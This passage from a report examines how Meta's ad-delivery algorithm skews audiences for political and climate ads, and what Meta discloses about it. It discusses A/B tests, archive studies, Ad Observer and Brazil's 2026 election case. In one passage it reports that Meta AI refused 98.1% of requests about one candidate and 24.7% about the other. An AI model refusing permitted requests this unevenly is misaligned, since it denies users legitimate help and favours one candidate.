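The Lift figure confirms that the random assignment works, which is useful to an advertiser measuring whether a campaign had any effect, but it is not evidence that the algorithm delivers ads evenly. If the algorithm steered an ad toward men, both the group shown the ad and the group it was withheld from would skew male, so the two groups would still match.

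Some of the 22% is probably due to chance. The researchers used a 10% sample of showings and kept tests with as few as 30 sampled showings per ad. With two groups of 30, random variation alone produces a difference above 0.2 more than 40% of the time. But chance can't easily explain all of it, since 25% of the differences were statistically significant and chance alone should make only 5% significant.

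Burtch and colleagues argue that the divergence is useful because an advertiser choosing between two ads wants to know how each will perform when Meta delivers it normally, which includes Meta's choice of audience. This is reasonable for a shop that will run the winning ad on Instagram, but less helpful to a city like Detroit, which wanted to use the results for posters and flyers, or to a party that wants to know which message persuades people who usually vote for its opponents.

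They then looked for settings that reduce the divergence. They first compared pairs of ads with the same goal, then pairs that also shared an audience, budget and bidding method. The table gives the percentage of differences above 0.2.

| Objective | Same goal | Same goal, audience, budget and bids |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (such as reach) | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Conversions | 16.8% | 14.4% |
| Leads | 21.9% | 22.9% |
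| Engagement | 24.5% | 27.6% |
| Traffic | 26.3% | 28.8% |

Matching the settings reduced the imbalance substantially only for awareness campaigns. For traffic, the objective Ali and colleagues used with their voter lists, the imbalance was slightly higher among the matched tests. The average across all 46,912 matched tests was about 25%, slightly above the full-sample average. An advertiser who gives two ads the same settings but asks for clicks should therefore still expect them to reach different people.

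The researchers narrowed the 612 matched awareness tests to the three in which each ad used a single still image, different from the others, and there were almost no repeat showings. None of the differences in these tests exceeded 0.2, and about 5% were statistically significant, as expected by chance. A search of the previous two years found 17 more such tests, in which 2.8% of the differences exceeded 0.2 and again about 5% were significant. Burtch and colleagues also found no imbalance in a test that one of them had run with five images, the reach objective, one showing per person per week, and placement only in the Facebook feed.

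Three tests, 17 further tests and a case study are limited evidence for a general rule, but they are still informative. The three tests covered about 360,000 people. The case study's sample had roughly 3,600 showings per ad, enough to detect a gap of three or four percentage points in the share of men. A gap as large as the one between the Sanders and Trump audiences would have been obvious.

The selection is a bigger concern than the sample size. Repeat showings are partly a result of delivery, so by keeping only the 5% of tests with the fewest repeat showings, the researchers may have picked campaigns that spread evenly. They also didn't check whether the 20 archived tests had the same schedule or a fixed placement. And whatever the settings, the algorithm may do little to sort people between two pictures of the same product. Click rates differed significantly in nine of the 20 tests, so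 some of the images did differ in appeal, but one image can appeal more to everybody without appealing to a different kind of person.

Burtch and colleagues reissued the study in December 2025 as a Marketing Science Institute working paper. The institute's summary says that advertisers can limit divergence "without disrupting standard marketing practices". That claim is hard to reconcile with a configuration that appeared in only three of the 181,890 A/B tests.

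### Whether this conflicts with the political results

Ali and colleagues matched most of the same settings in their paired tests, including the reach objective, and the Sanders ad still reached a more liberal audience every time. This suggests that matching settings is not enough to prevent the audiences from diverging.

Part of the disagreement may come from the threshold used to judge the gaps. The 30-point gap in North Carolina equals about 0.63 standard deviations, far above the threshold of 0.2, but that test optimized for clicks. The test with identical-looking ads optimized for reach, and its gap of under 10 points would have fallen below the threshold, as would every gap between the job ads in Detroit. Differences below this marketing-research threshold can still matter to a campaign in a close election.

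The measure used doesn't explain the larger gaps of around 35 points in the other reach tests. The content of the ads seems a more likely reason, since few pairs of commercial images divide people as sharply as two presidential candidates do. Many of the audiences were also small, and smaller audiences tended to have stronger skew. Meta has also rebuilt its ranking system since then. Any of these could reconcile the findings, but the published data aren't enough to tell which does.

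*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) reports a political experiment that used the settings Burtch and colleagues recommend. It showed Facebook posts about environmental justice to about a million Americans in spring 2025. As a further precaution, Donati and Song set a budget large enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen areas, because the algorithm can't leave anyone out if an ad reaches the whole target audience.

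The four versions of the posts reached almost identical audiences, between 52.2% and 52.5% men, at similar prices. But all four had the same picture and text and differed only in the comments underneath, so Facebook's system had few differences in content to sort by. The experiment is better evidence about whether user reactions affect delivery. Opposing comments raised likes, comments and shares by about 43% compared with no comments, but the mix of ages and genders didn't change. However, such reactions were rare, at around two per 10,000 people, and the researchers had no measure of each viewer's politics.

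A direct test would run several Democratic and several Republican ads through Meta's A/B tool with the strict settings, using a list of registered voters in which each voter's region indicates their party. It would include several copies of each ad and be repeated with a smaller audience, with automatic placement and with the traffic objective. If the party gap disappeared under the strict settings and returned as they were loosened, campaigns could avoid most of the skew by changing how they buy ads. If the gap remained under the strict settings, Meta's predictions would be skewing audiences even for advertisers who asked only for reach.

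Meta could get an answer sooner by publishing the same balance checks for only the A/B tests that political advertisers have run. It already has the records of those tests and the 72 numbers for each user.

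## What has been measured for climate ads

An environmental group faces much the same problem as a party trying to win over its opponents' voters. If Facebook shows an ad for wind power mostly to people who already want more wind farms, the ad has little chance of persuading anyone.

*Is the Facebook Ad Algorithm a Climate Discourse Influencer?*, a 2023 workshop study by Sankaranarayanan, Hemberg and colleagues, tested how Facebook delivers climate ads. One of the four researchers, Piotr Sapiezynski, had also worked on the American campaign-ad experiment. They found that Facebook favoured people in certain places and demographic groups, at least partly because of the image in the ad. They also found that Facebook was biased in how it delivered ads picturing non-renewable energy and didn't always follow the targeting they requested. This account is based on the published abstract, which gives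 no figures and doesn't state which groups saw more of which ads.

The result for images fits *Discrimination through optimization*, which found that the picture had the most effect on who saw bodybuilding and cosmetics ads. This could matter a good deal for climate campaigns, because both sides may use the same pictures. A group that wants to close a coal plant may well show the plant in its ad. If Facebook's models respond mainly to the picture, that ad could go to people who like ads from the coal industry. This is a guess, and researchers could test it by running the same picture with opposite messages.

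The result for targeting is harder to interpret. Facebook may have shown ads to people outside the requested audience, which would be a targeting error, or it may have neglected part of that audience, which would be delivery skew.

### What advertisers choose to run

Who sees climate ads depends first on who buys them. *How Do US Congress Members Advertise Climate Change* (Aisenpreis, Gyrst and Sekara, 2023) covers 602,546 ads that members of Congress ran on Meta's platforms, mostly between May 2018 and November 2021. Of these, 19,176 (3.2%) were about climate. Democrats ran 19,107 of the climate ads, or 99.6%, though the abstract gives the share as 99.7%. Ten politicians, all Democrats, accounted for 72% of the impressions.

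The search terms may explain some of this imbalance. The team searched for "climate" or "global warming", so they counted a Republican ad about petrol prices or pipeline jobs only if it used one of those terms. Still, Facebook had almost no Republican ads that mentioned climate, so users would have seen a one-sided set of these ads even if Facebook had delivered them perfectly evenly.

The few Republican ads seem to have been cheap to show. Aisenpreis and colleagues report an average of 72 impressions per dollar for Republicans' climate ads and 25 for Democrats', a difference of 188%. As with the German parties, averaging ad by ad makes the gap look larger. In total, Republicans got 1.17 million impressions for $21,000, or about 56 per dollar, and Democrats got 112 million for just over $3 million, or about 37 per dollar, a difference of about 50%.

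Rounding probably adds to the gap too. At least 53% of the climate ads fell into the lowest published range for both cost and impressions, and Democrats ran nearly all of these. The team valued the lowest cost range at its upper limit of $100. If the team did the same for impressions, each of these ads counts as 1,000 impressions for $100, or 10 per dollar, regardless of its actual cost and impressions.

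Aisenpreis and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only delivery. Democrats' climate ads reached younger people than Republicans' did, but so did their ads on other subjects. The age difference therefore seems to have more to do with the party than with climate.

*Sponsored messaging about climate change on Facebook* (2022) covers 215,520 ads from before April 2020, which cost an estimated $45.6 million. Political advertisers spent the most in the United States and environmental groups the most in Britain. In Canada, political advertisers, environmental groups and companies all spent heavily. This study, too, measures delivery and not targeting. It complicates the use of impressions per dollar as a price, because users' unpaid sharing can change the figure substantially and may make an ad look cheap.

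*Climate Change and Digital Advertising* (2021), by the climate think tank InfluenceMap, covers 25,147 ads that 25 oil and gas companies, trade associations and advocacy groups ran in the United States in 2020. More men than women saw the ads overall, but more women than men saw the ones that presented the industry as part of the solution to climate change. Those ads cost about $15 per thousand impressions, while ads about the everyday benefits of oil and gas cost about $25 and went more to older people.

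Meta's system could produce this split by itself if women respond more to promises of lower emissions. But the American Petroleum Institute ran thousands of ads about climate solutions, while ExxonMobil concentrated on the everyday benefits, so the split could equally come from the advertisers targeting different audiences. InfluenceMap says the ads "targeted" oil-producing and swing states, but its figures show only where people saw them.

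### Studies of targeting

Kubinec and Mahajan (2025) had data on both targeting and delivery for *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*. They selected 1,176,612 climate-related ads from Meta's archive, excluding election ads, and linked them to a second dataset that records the location, age, gender and language each advertiser chose.

The researchers looked for greenwashing, or misleading claims about the environmental effects of a product or practice, and especially for a "political" kind meant to prevent regulation of fossil fuels. They had six language models judge every ad, added keywords and a model that detects political stances, and combined the results into a score. With this score, they could confidently classify only 21.8% of the ads, 3.1% as political greenwashing and 18.7% as free of it.

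Kubinec and Mahajan then calculated an average score for the ads aimed at each of about 2,250 American counties, giving more weight to ads with more impressions. Scores were higher in counties that stand to lose more from a move away from fossil fuels, and this link was stronger where fewer people voted Republican. In one model, the score rises by 0.47 for each extra unit of that risk where Republicans win 30% of the vote, and by 0.20 where they win 70%.

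The abstract's description of greenwashing as "micro-targeted at left-leaning communities with fossil fuel assets" is easy to misread, because scores were generally higher in more Republican counties. The county models account for less than 5% of the variation in scores between counties.

Kubinec and Mahajan observe both targeting and delivery, but they merge the two instead of comparing them. For example, a greenwashing ad with a score of +2 and a climate-action ad with a score of −2 might target the same county. If each gets half the impressions, the county's score is 0. If Meta shows the greenwashing ad three times as often as the other, the score is +1, though neither advertiser has changed its targeting. Some of what looks like micro-targeting may therefore be delivery skew. Comparing the targeting and delivery data ad by ad would help separate the two effects.

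Islam and Goldwasser (2024), in *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs*, used data on who saw climate ads to infer whom the advertisers had targeted. They started with 21,372 American climate ads, mostly from 2021, and kept those that only one gender or only one of four age groups had seen. They treated these 227 ads, about 1% of the total, as targeted. They then asked OpenAI's o1-preview model to guess each ad's audience from its text, and it was right for 201 of them.

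The model's explanations for its correct guesses included themes such as caregiving for women and technology or the economy for men. It assigned an ad about wind turbines creating habitats for fish to men, with the explanation that men might be interested in fishing. These explanations reflect the model's associations and aren't evidence of what the advertisers intended.

Islam and Goldwasser observed only delivery, and they accept that the advertisers may have intended something else. If only women saw an ad, the advertiser may have selected women, or hardly anyone may have seen the ad. If six people picked at random see an ad, all six will be of the same gender about one time in 32. The selection rule also discards any ad whose audience was 70% or 90% female, which is where most delivery skew would appear. Still, the model's accuracy suggests that the text of some climate ads is enough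 to predict who sees them, and Meta's own models could presumably make similar predictions.

### Why place, age and gender are weak stand-ins

The archive studies didn't measure what the people who saw the ads thought about climate change. The audience data cover place, age and gender, which are only loosely related to climate opinion. The table shows the percentage of American adults who say the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, from a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026). The party columns include people who lean towards that party.

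| Age | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 39% | 78% |
| 30–49 | 50% | 24% | 75% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 15% | 74% |
| 65 and over | 40% | 8% | 73% |

An audience entirely under 30 would differ in average opinion from one entirely over 65 by 21 points. Real age skews are much smaller. If 30% of an audience came from the youngest group instead of the oldest, its average opinion would change by only about 6 points. An all-Democratic audience would differ from an all-Republican one by 54 points (75% against 21%), and the two could be the same age.

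Location is also a weak guide to people's views on climate change. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Yale Climate Opinion Maps 2024* estimate that 53% of people in Emery County, Utah, think global warming is happening, compared with 72% in neighbouring Grand County. The Ad Library gives locations by state, which hides such differences. Even within Grand County, more than a quarter of people don't think global warming is happening. Kennedy and Pula also found that the share of people who think extreme weather has become more frequent ranged from 64% to 73% between regions, but from 49% to 85% between the parties.

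The evidence on gender is thinner. The Story Exchange's *More Women Than Men Say Climate Is a Top Voting Issue* reports that women make up 62% of the current and prospective voters engaged by the Environmental Voter Project, a group that encourages climate-conscious citizens to vote. If these people are typical of climate-minded voters and women are half the electorate, a 60% female audience would contain only about 5% more climate-minded voters than an evenly split one.

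Party is a much better guide, but an audit by party could still miss the skew that matters. For example, an ad for solar panels might reach equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats while going mostly to the people in each party who already worry about the climate.

### How to audit delivery by climate opinion

Researchers can simulate users with known opinions, as the campaign group Global Witness did in *Big tech failing to live up to pledges on climate disinformation* (2022). Facebook recommended 18 pages to a simulated user who liked climate-sceptic pages, and all but one contained climate disinformation. The BBC's *Facebook drives sceptics towards climate denial* reports that the group also created a comparison user who followed scientific bodies. Meta replied that its systems are designed to reduce misinformation. The test covered recommended pages, not ads, and Meta's rules have changed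 since. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025) found that Meta now covers climate disinformation only under its general misinformation categories.

An audit of ads would work better with real people, but asking them which ads they remember isn't enough. In the April 2026 survey for *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026), 24% of Americans said they heard about global warming on social media at least once a month, and 26% said they never did. The survey can't show whether Facebook withheld climate posts and ads from the people who said never or whether they scrolled past them.

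No public register lists people's climate opinions as voter files list their party, so an auditor would have to ask people and then adapt the regional method:

1. Survey a large number of Americans about climate change, and ask for their consent to match their contact details to Facebook accounts and show them test ads.
2. Sort them by whether they think global warming is happening (yes, no or don't know).
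3. Divide the country's media markets into three sets and build three lists, as in the table below, with equal numbers of each opinion.
4. Upload each list as a custom audience.
5. Run the climate ads and a neutral ad to all three lists, and collect the reach for each market.

| | Market set 1 | Market set 2 | Market set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A | Yes | Don't know | No |
| List B | No | Yes | Don't know |
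| List C | Don't know | No | Yes |

Each opinion appears once in each set of markets, so averaging the three lists cancels out local tastes. The design also includes undecided people, whom the party audits left out. It gives respondents some privacy, because each list mixes all three opinions and the auditor never sends Meta anyone's answer.

For each list, the auditor would subtract the "yes" share of the neutral ad's audience from the "yes" share of the climate ad's audience, then average the three differences. If the climate ad's shares were 45%, 41% and 43% and the neutral ad's were 35%, 32% and 35%, the skew would be 9 points towards people who think warming is happening.

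The auditor should choose the question before seeing any results, because wording can change who counts as a sceptic. In spring 2026, 59% of the people surveyed by Leiserowitz and colleagues said warming was mostly human-caused, but only 48% of those surveyed by Kennedy and Pula did. A simpler question is whether warming is happening, to which 68% of people in the April survey answered yes, 16% no and 16% don't know. In *Global Warming’s Six Americas, Fall 2024*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal divide Americans into six groups, from the Alarmed (26%) to the Dismissive. This measure is more detailed, but an audit using it would need six sets of markets and a larger survey.

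Even with three groups, the survey would probably be the most expensive part. The auditor would need about 19,000 respondents to put 1,000 people who answer "no" on each list. If Facebook matched half of the people on the lists, each list would contain 1,500 accounts. If each ad reached 600 people per list, only a skew of more than about 4 points would be significant at the 99% level, before allowing for differences between copies of the same ad. People who agree to take part may not be typical Americans, but every ad would be aimed at the same volunteers, so the comparison between ads would still be fair.

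The audit would use paired ads, as *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) did. The ads should all come from one account and have the same budget, schedule and reach objective. The auditor should restrict placement to the Facebook feed, as Burtch and colleagues did, and turn off automatic changes to the ads.

The auditor could test what in an ad causes the skew by combining pictures of wind turbines and coal plants with text for and against clean energy, using several pictures of each kind and several copies of each ad. Repeating the test on Republicans alone would show whether Meta's system sorts people by something closer to climate opinion than party. If the coal pictures drew a more sceptical audience whatever the text, an environmental group could reduce the skew by choosing different pictures. If the text mattered more, the group would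 have to change its message or pay more to reach the people it wants to persuade.

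## What advertisers, users and researchers are told about delivery

Meta gives advertisers, users and researchers different facts about ad delivery, but it reports nothing about viewers' opinions. An environmental group would therefore need its own survey to learn whether its ads had reached climate sceptics.

### What advertisers see

An advertiser knows its own objective, budget, bid and uploaded lists, which outsiders mostly have to guess. Meta also reports the ad's results, which the advertiser can break down by placement, age, gender and region, but not by politics. A campaign that uploads a list of 50,000 voters learns how many people the ad reached but not which ones, so it can't check them against the voter file. To count the Republicans it reached, it would have to put them in a separate list before buying the ad.

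The price is just as hard to judge. Meta doesn't tell an advertiser what a rival paid to reach the same people, and the Ad Library gives only ranges for spending and impressions. If a rival's ad cost between $100 and $199 and had between 10,000 and 14,999 impressions, the rival paid between $6.67 and $19.90 per thousand impressions. Even an exact price wouldn't help much, since the rival may have targeted different people.

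Facebook introduced three rankings in 2019 that come closest to giving advertisers a comparison. They rate an ad's perceived quality, expected engagement and expected conversions against those of other ads competing for the same audience. An advertiser that sees a low ranking can infer that its ad is probably expensive to show. But each ranking covers the whole audience, so an ad could rank as average because Democrats like it and Republicans don't.

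### What users see

Anyone who sees an ad on Facebook or Instagram can choose "Why am I seeing this ad?" from a menu. The explanation gives some of the advertiser's choices, such as an age range, a place, or an uploaded list that includes the user. Since February 2023, it has also summarised the kinds of activity, on and off Meta's apps, that may have informed the models that select ads.

That summary at least shows that Meta had a part in choosing the ad, but omits the estimated action rate, the price of the impression and the ads that lost the auction. A left-leaning user might learn that an interest in hiking helped select a clean-energy ad, but not that a right-leaning neighbour in the same target audience was half as likely to see it.

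The older explanations were unreliable even about targeting. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) bought Facebook ads aimed at volunteers and compared the explanations with the settings they had used. The explanations gave at most one of the detailed attributes they had selected, usually the most common one. Someone targeted for both a rare and a common interest would therefore usually learn only about the common one, which reveals much less about the advertiser's intentions. Meta has since expanded the explanations, so the result may no longer hold.

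Users can get an explanation only for ads they see, so a conservative in Michigan who never saw the Sanders ad couldn't click on it to get one.

### What researchers can look up

Researchers have two main sources. The Ad Library is open to everyone and keeps political and social-issue ads for seven years. The Ad Targeting Dataset, which Meta extended to ads from around the world in 2022, is open only to approved researchers. Bär and colleagues used both for their German study, and Kubinec and Mahajan used both to study climate ads.

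| Information | Where it is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text, images and link | Ad Library | |
| Page and declared payer | Ad Library | Who funds the payer |
| Dates and networks | Ad Library | How impressions divide between networks |
| Cost and impressions | Ad Library | Exact figures (it gives ranges) |
| Size of the targeted audience | Ad Library | Exact figure (it gives a range) |
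| Who saw the ad | Ad Library | Everything except age, gender and region |
| Age, gender, place and language chosen | Ad Targeting Dataset | |
| Interests, behaviours and employers included or excluded | Ad Targeting Dataset | How many viewers had each trait |
| Use of uploaded lists and lookalikes | Ad Targeting Dataset | Who was on the lists |
| Objective and bid | Neither | |
| Estimated action rates, quality scores and rival bids | Neither | |

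The missing campaign objective may be the most serious gap, and it would be easy to fill. A researcher who can't tell whether a party asked for clicks or reach may mistake the effect of that choice for favouritism by Meta.

The targeting data can also be less informative than it looks. In Germany, Bär and colleagues found that parties relied more on excluding people than on selecting them, which suggests that they started with broad audiences and let Meta decide who in them saw the ads. If a party excludes a few interests from an audience of millions, researchers can learn little from its settings about who saw the ad. And when a party selects people interested in environmentalism, nobody outside Meta can check how many of the ad's viewers had that interest.

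The payer's name does not always show who is behind an ad. Kubinec and Mahajan report that much of the political greenwashing they identified came from organisations with undisclosed links to the fossil fuel industry. A researcher who grouped advertisers by their declared names could count an oil company's messages as those of a citizens' group.

Some ads are also in the wrong part of the archive. Advertisers are supposed to declare political ads, and Facebook looks for any they don't declare. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, checked 33.8 million ads from pages that had run at least one political ad. Facebook had to judge about 189,000 undeclared ads and got 83% of them wrong. It missed 61% more ads than it flagged, and 55% of those it flagged in the United States weren't political.

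The roughly 117,000 missed ads are equal to only about 3% of the 4.2 million political ads in the sample. This is probably a small problem for an archive study of a major party, but it could be much worse for climate ads, where a company may not regard its message as political. The sample left out pages that had never declared a political ad, so the true number of missed ads must be higher. Outside the European Union, an ad that Meta doesn't class as political normally leaves the Ad Library when it stops running, and its cost and impressions never appear there.

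A fault removed about 74,000 political ads from the archive two days before the British general election of December 2019.

### How much the published fields explain

One way to test these disclosures is to see how well an outsider can use them to predict what a party gets for its money. The random forest that Bär and colleagues trained on German ads explained 40% of the variation in impressions per euro. That percentage is the model's R²:

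R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared deviations from the average)

A score of 0 means that the model predicts no better than guessing the average for every ad, and a score of 1 means that it predicts every ad perfectly. Because the score is based on squared errors, 0.4 overstates how much the model reduces the typical error. That error was 124 impressions per euro, which implies about 160 for guessing the average every time. Using all the published information therefore reduced the typical error by less than a quarter. A party that suspected it had overpaid for an ad couldn't have used this model to find out.

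The algorithm didn't necessarily cause the other 60%, which also reflects rounding, unpublished choices such as objectives, and chance. Rounding alone can make four ads that all get exactly 100 impressions per euro look very different if a researcher uses the middle of each published range, as Bär and colleagues did.

| True cost | True impressions | Middle of the ranges | Apparent impressions per euro |
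|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 500 | €50 and 500 | 10 |
| €15 | 1,500 | €50 and 1,500 | 30 |
| €45 | 4,500 | €50 and 4,500 | 90 |
| €95 | 9,500 | €50 and 9,500 | 190 |

Here the highest price appears to be 19 times the lowest, although every advertiser paid the same. No information about targeting would explain the difference.

The 40% could also include effects of Meta's algorithm, so it doesn't measure the advertisers' share. If Meta's system charged more to reach women, a model given each ad's gender setting could predict the higher price, and the algorithm's effect would count as explained. The same goes for any favouritism towards a party, since the model was also given the party that ran each ad. A high score therefore wouldn't be evidence of fairness, although a low one is evidence of poor disclosure.

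The 40% figure also depends on the model. The Ad Library contains every ad's full text and pictures, and a model that used them better might score higher.

Ads with detailed targeting got more impressions per euro than other ads for the Left, the FDP and the AfD, but fewer for the Greens, the SPD and the Union. Bär and colleagues suggest that some parties' targeting was narrower or aimed at people who are more expensive to reach. Differences in the ads' objectives could produce the same pattern, but nobody can check this without knowing what the objectives were.

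Meta could test which omissions matter by fitting the same model to its own records. It could first replace the ranges with exact figures, then add the objective and the bid, and publish the score at each step. If exact figures alone raised the score from 0.4 to 0.7, the use of ranges would account for much of what the model had failed to explain. If the score stayed low even after Meta had added every choice the advertiser made, there would be more reason to suspect the auction itself.

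### Copying ads from users' screens

Researchers can avoid relying on Meta's archives by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the ads they see. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, started collecting political ads this way in 2017. In January 2019, Facebook changed its site's code and the tool stopped working.

Laura Edelson and other researchers at New York University launched a similar extension, Ad Observer, in 2020. It copied each ad on a volunteer's Facebook page and its "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanation, and sent both to a database. The researchers could look for political ads missing from the Ad Library and see some targeting details that Meta didn't yet publish.

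In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the team shut the project down because Facebook's terms forbid automated data collection. On August 3, 2021, it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the Ad Library's data feed. Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

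Facebook's privacy argument was weak in this case, though it had reason to be careful about researchers and personal data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. The people who hadn't consented seem to have been mainly advertisers, whose names appear on their ads. The acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research, and Facebook conceded that the order had not forced it to disable the accounts.

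Even if Facebook hadn't interfered, Ad Observer couldn't have measured delivery skew well, because its volunteers were not typical users and it worked only in desktop browsers, while most people use Facebook on phones. The Markup partly addressed these problems in its Citizen Browser project, which began at about the same time, by paying a panel of Americans whose politics and demographics it knew. Later projects, including the Australian Ad Observatory and Northeastern University's National Internet Observatory, have also relied on volunteers and panels, and the National Internet Observatory collects data from phones as well.

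Even a good panel is too small to audit most individual ads. If an ad reaches 500,000 of 200 million users, a panel of 10,000 people should contain about 25 who saw it. If 69% of those 25 are Democrats, the 99% confidence interval is plus or minus about 24 points. Panels are better suited to measuring all of a large campaign's ads together, but even then they can't separate the campaign's targeting from Meta's delivery. Meta's dataset has replaced some of what Ad Observer collected about targeting, but it can't serve as an independent check on Meta.

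### The Brazilian election of 2026

In October 2026, a presidential campaign and a national court both tried to get better delivery data from Meta. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused the company of limiting his reach to help Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, his opponent in the runoff. The complaint covered both unpaid posts and ads.

According to *Meta alega problemas técnicos para menor alcance de Lula nas redes* (Pordeus León, 2026), Lula's party calculated that Bolsonaro's page had on average 2.96 times as much engagement as Lula's, with 17.2% fewer followers. The campaign's evidence was suggestive at best, because engagement measures how people respond to posts, and Bolsonaro's followers may have been more eager to respond.

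Meta called the accusations false and blamed technical faults, many of which, it said, weren't limited to Brazil or to particular accounts. IstoÉ Dinheiro's *Meta nega ao TSE favorecimento a Flávio Bolsonaro e reconhece falhas* (2026) reports that one worldwide fault disrupted view counting for 18 hours on October 7. Meta also acknowledged a problem with Lula's ad account. Outsiders can't tell a counting fault from a real loss of audience, because the displayed count falls in both cases. The campaign objected that Meta had offered no evidence that the problem with its ads had affected other Brazilian candidates.

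Then the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo obtained internal messages from Meta. They pointed to restrictions on Lula's ads and improper recommendations of Bolsonaro's profile, according to RT Brasil's *Meta admite falhas que prejudicaram contas de Lula* (2026). The recommendations were improper because Brazilian rules bar platforms from recommending candidates' official profiles during the campaign. Employees had warned that Lula's profile had been unable to promote posts on Instagram for almost 24 hours, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Mensagens internas da Meta apontam falhas que afetaram Lula e favoreceram Flávio* (2026). The Russian state owns both outlets, but Brasil de Fato's *Meta reconhece, em mensagens internas, prejuízo a Lula* (2026) describes the messages similarly.

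The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) ordered Meta to take 17 steps, including treating both campaigns equally and supplying technical information about reach. Pontes (2026) reports in *Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais* that Meta's reply of October 19 contained no reach data. Meta instead cited a remark by the judge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, that electoral law guarantees equal rules and criteria, not equal results. This may be a sound reading of the law, but it doesn't show whether delivery was equal, because equal rules can still produce unequal delivery, as they did for the Sanders and Trump ads.

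Meta discussed reach in a filing on November 6, after Lula won the runoff. *Meta nega ao TSE distribuição enviesada de conteúdo em campanhas* (Richter, 2026) quotes the company as arguing that Lula posted more often and reached more people in total, but Bolsonaro reached more people per post. Lula's posts reached 1.5 times as many people on Instagram, according to Correio do Povo's *Meta diz ao TSE que posts de Lula alcançaram 1,5x mais pessoas*.

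Those figures and the campaign's can both be true. Suppose Bolsonaro posts 20 times and reaches 3 million people each time, while Lula posts 100 times and reaches 1 million each time. Bolsonaro reaches three times as many people per post, but Lula could still reach more people overall if each of his posts reaches different people. Neither comparison shows whether Meta held Lula back. Testing that would require a baseline, such as the share of his own followers who saw similar posts before and after the suspected change.

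On November 10, the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million. In the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the judges accepted that Meta had lifted the restrictions it had wrongly applied to the campaign's ad account and had made up for the promotion the campaign had bought but not received. But they found Meta had only partly complied with the order not to reduce the distribution of political content, because it relied on general declarations of equal treatment. About a fifth of its records of suspended ads were incomplete, and so was its information on reach. Some answers came in a foreign language or as aggregated data.

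The clearest disparity in the ruling concerned Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Meta's data showed that, before corrections, the chatbot had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other. Users had complained that it would make images supporting Bolsonaro but not Lula. The cause may have been clumsy filtering, since Pontes reports that Meta responded by making the chatbot also reject requests that used the candidates' first names. Once Meta had to supply separate counts for each candidate, the court could see a large gap without proving motive, but no comparable count exists for the delivery of the candidates' ads.

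The judges did not find that Meta had intended to favour Bolsonaro. But they used a fast procedure that doesn't allow expert examination, so their decision doesn't establish that delivery was fair. Outsiders still can't tell how many voters missed Lula's ads during the restriction, or whether the replacement showings reached the same people. The Ad Library might show a gap in the campaign's ads, but not whether the campaign had stopped buying them or Meta had blocked them.

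On the day of the ruling, Brazil's Federal Police opened an investigation into foreign interference that will also cover possible manipulation of algorithms, according to Lourenço (2026) in *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season*. The electoral court is still examining whether Meta favoured any candidate and has set no deadline, according to Agência Brasil's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026).

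## Whether skewed delivery changes what people know and how they vote

Even if Brazil's electoral court concludes that Meta favoured a candidate, that wouldn't show that anybody voted differently. The case that skewed delivery harms democracy rests on three claims: that political ads reach lopsided audiences, that people therefore see a lopsided mix of political messages, and that this mix changes what they believe or how they vote. Ali and colleagues produced good evidence of lopsided audiences, but they didn't measure anyone's whole feed, what people knew or how they voted. They wrote only that skewed delivery "might play a role in political polarization" by creating filter bubbles, in which people hear mostly from their own side.

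### One ad's audience and one person's feed

Even a large skew in delivery can affect only a small share of the people a campaign targets. Suppose a campaign targets 50,000 Democrats and 50,000 Republicans and can afford to reach 10,000 of them. With even delivery, 5,000 Republicans would see the ad, or 10% of those targeted. If the audience were 69% Democratic, like that of the Sanders ad in North Carolina, 3,100 Republicans would see it, or 6.2%. Fewer than 4 in every 100 targeted Republicans would miss the ad because of the skew, and each would miss one item in a feed of hundreds.

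The change is bigger if every political ad is skewed. The average American Facebook user saw 23 political ads a week in the six weeks before the 2020 election (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026, *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*). Ads of all kinds make up about 13% of the Facebook feed (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026, *Social media advertising loads as prices*). The table applies these figures, slightly rounded, to a Republican who scrolls past 1,000 items a week. It assumes that both parties buy the same number of ads and that 69% of each party's ad showings go to its own side.

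| Items in the week | Even delivery | Skewed delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 870 | 870 |
| Other ads | 106 | 106 |
| Republican ads | 12 | 17 |
| Democratic ads | 12 | 7 |

Only five items in 1,000 change, yet the Democratic share of the political ads falls from half to under a third. Five items are probably trivial in a presidential race, which voters also hear about in the news and friends' posts. In a contest for county judge, the ads might be nearly everything a voter hears about the other candidate. Five in 1,000 is also an average, and exposure varies widely between users. The median user saw about nine political ads a week, and the top 1% saw at least 175.

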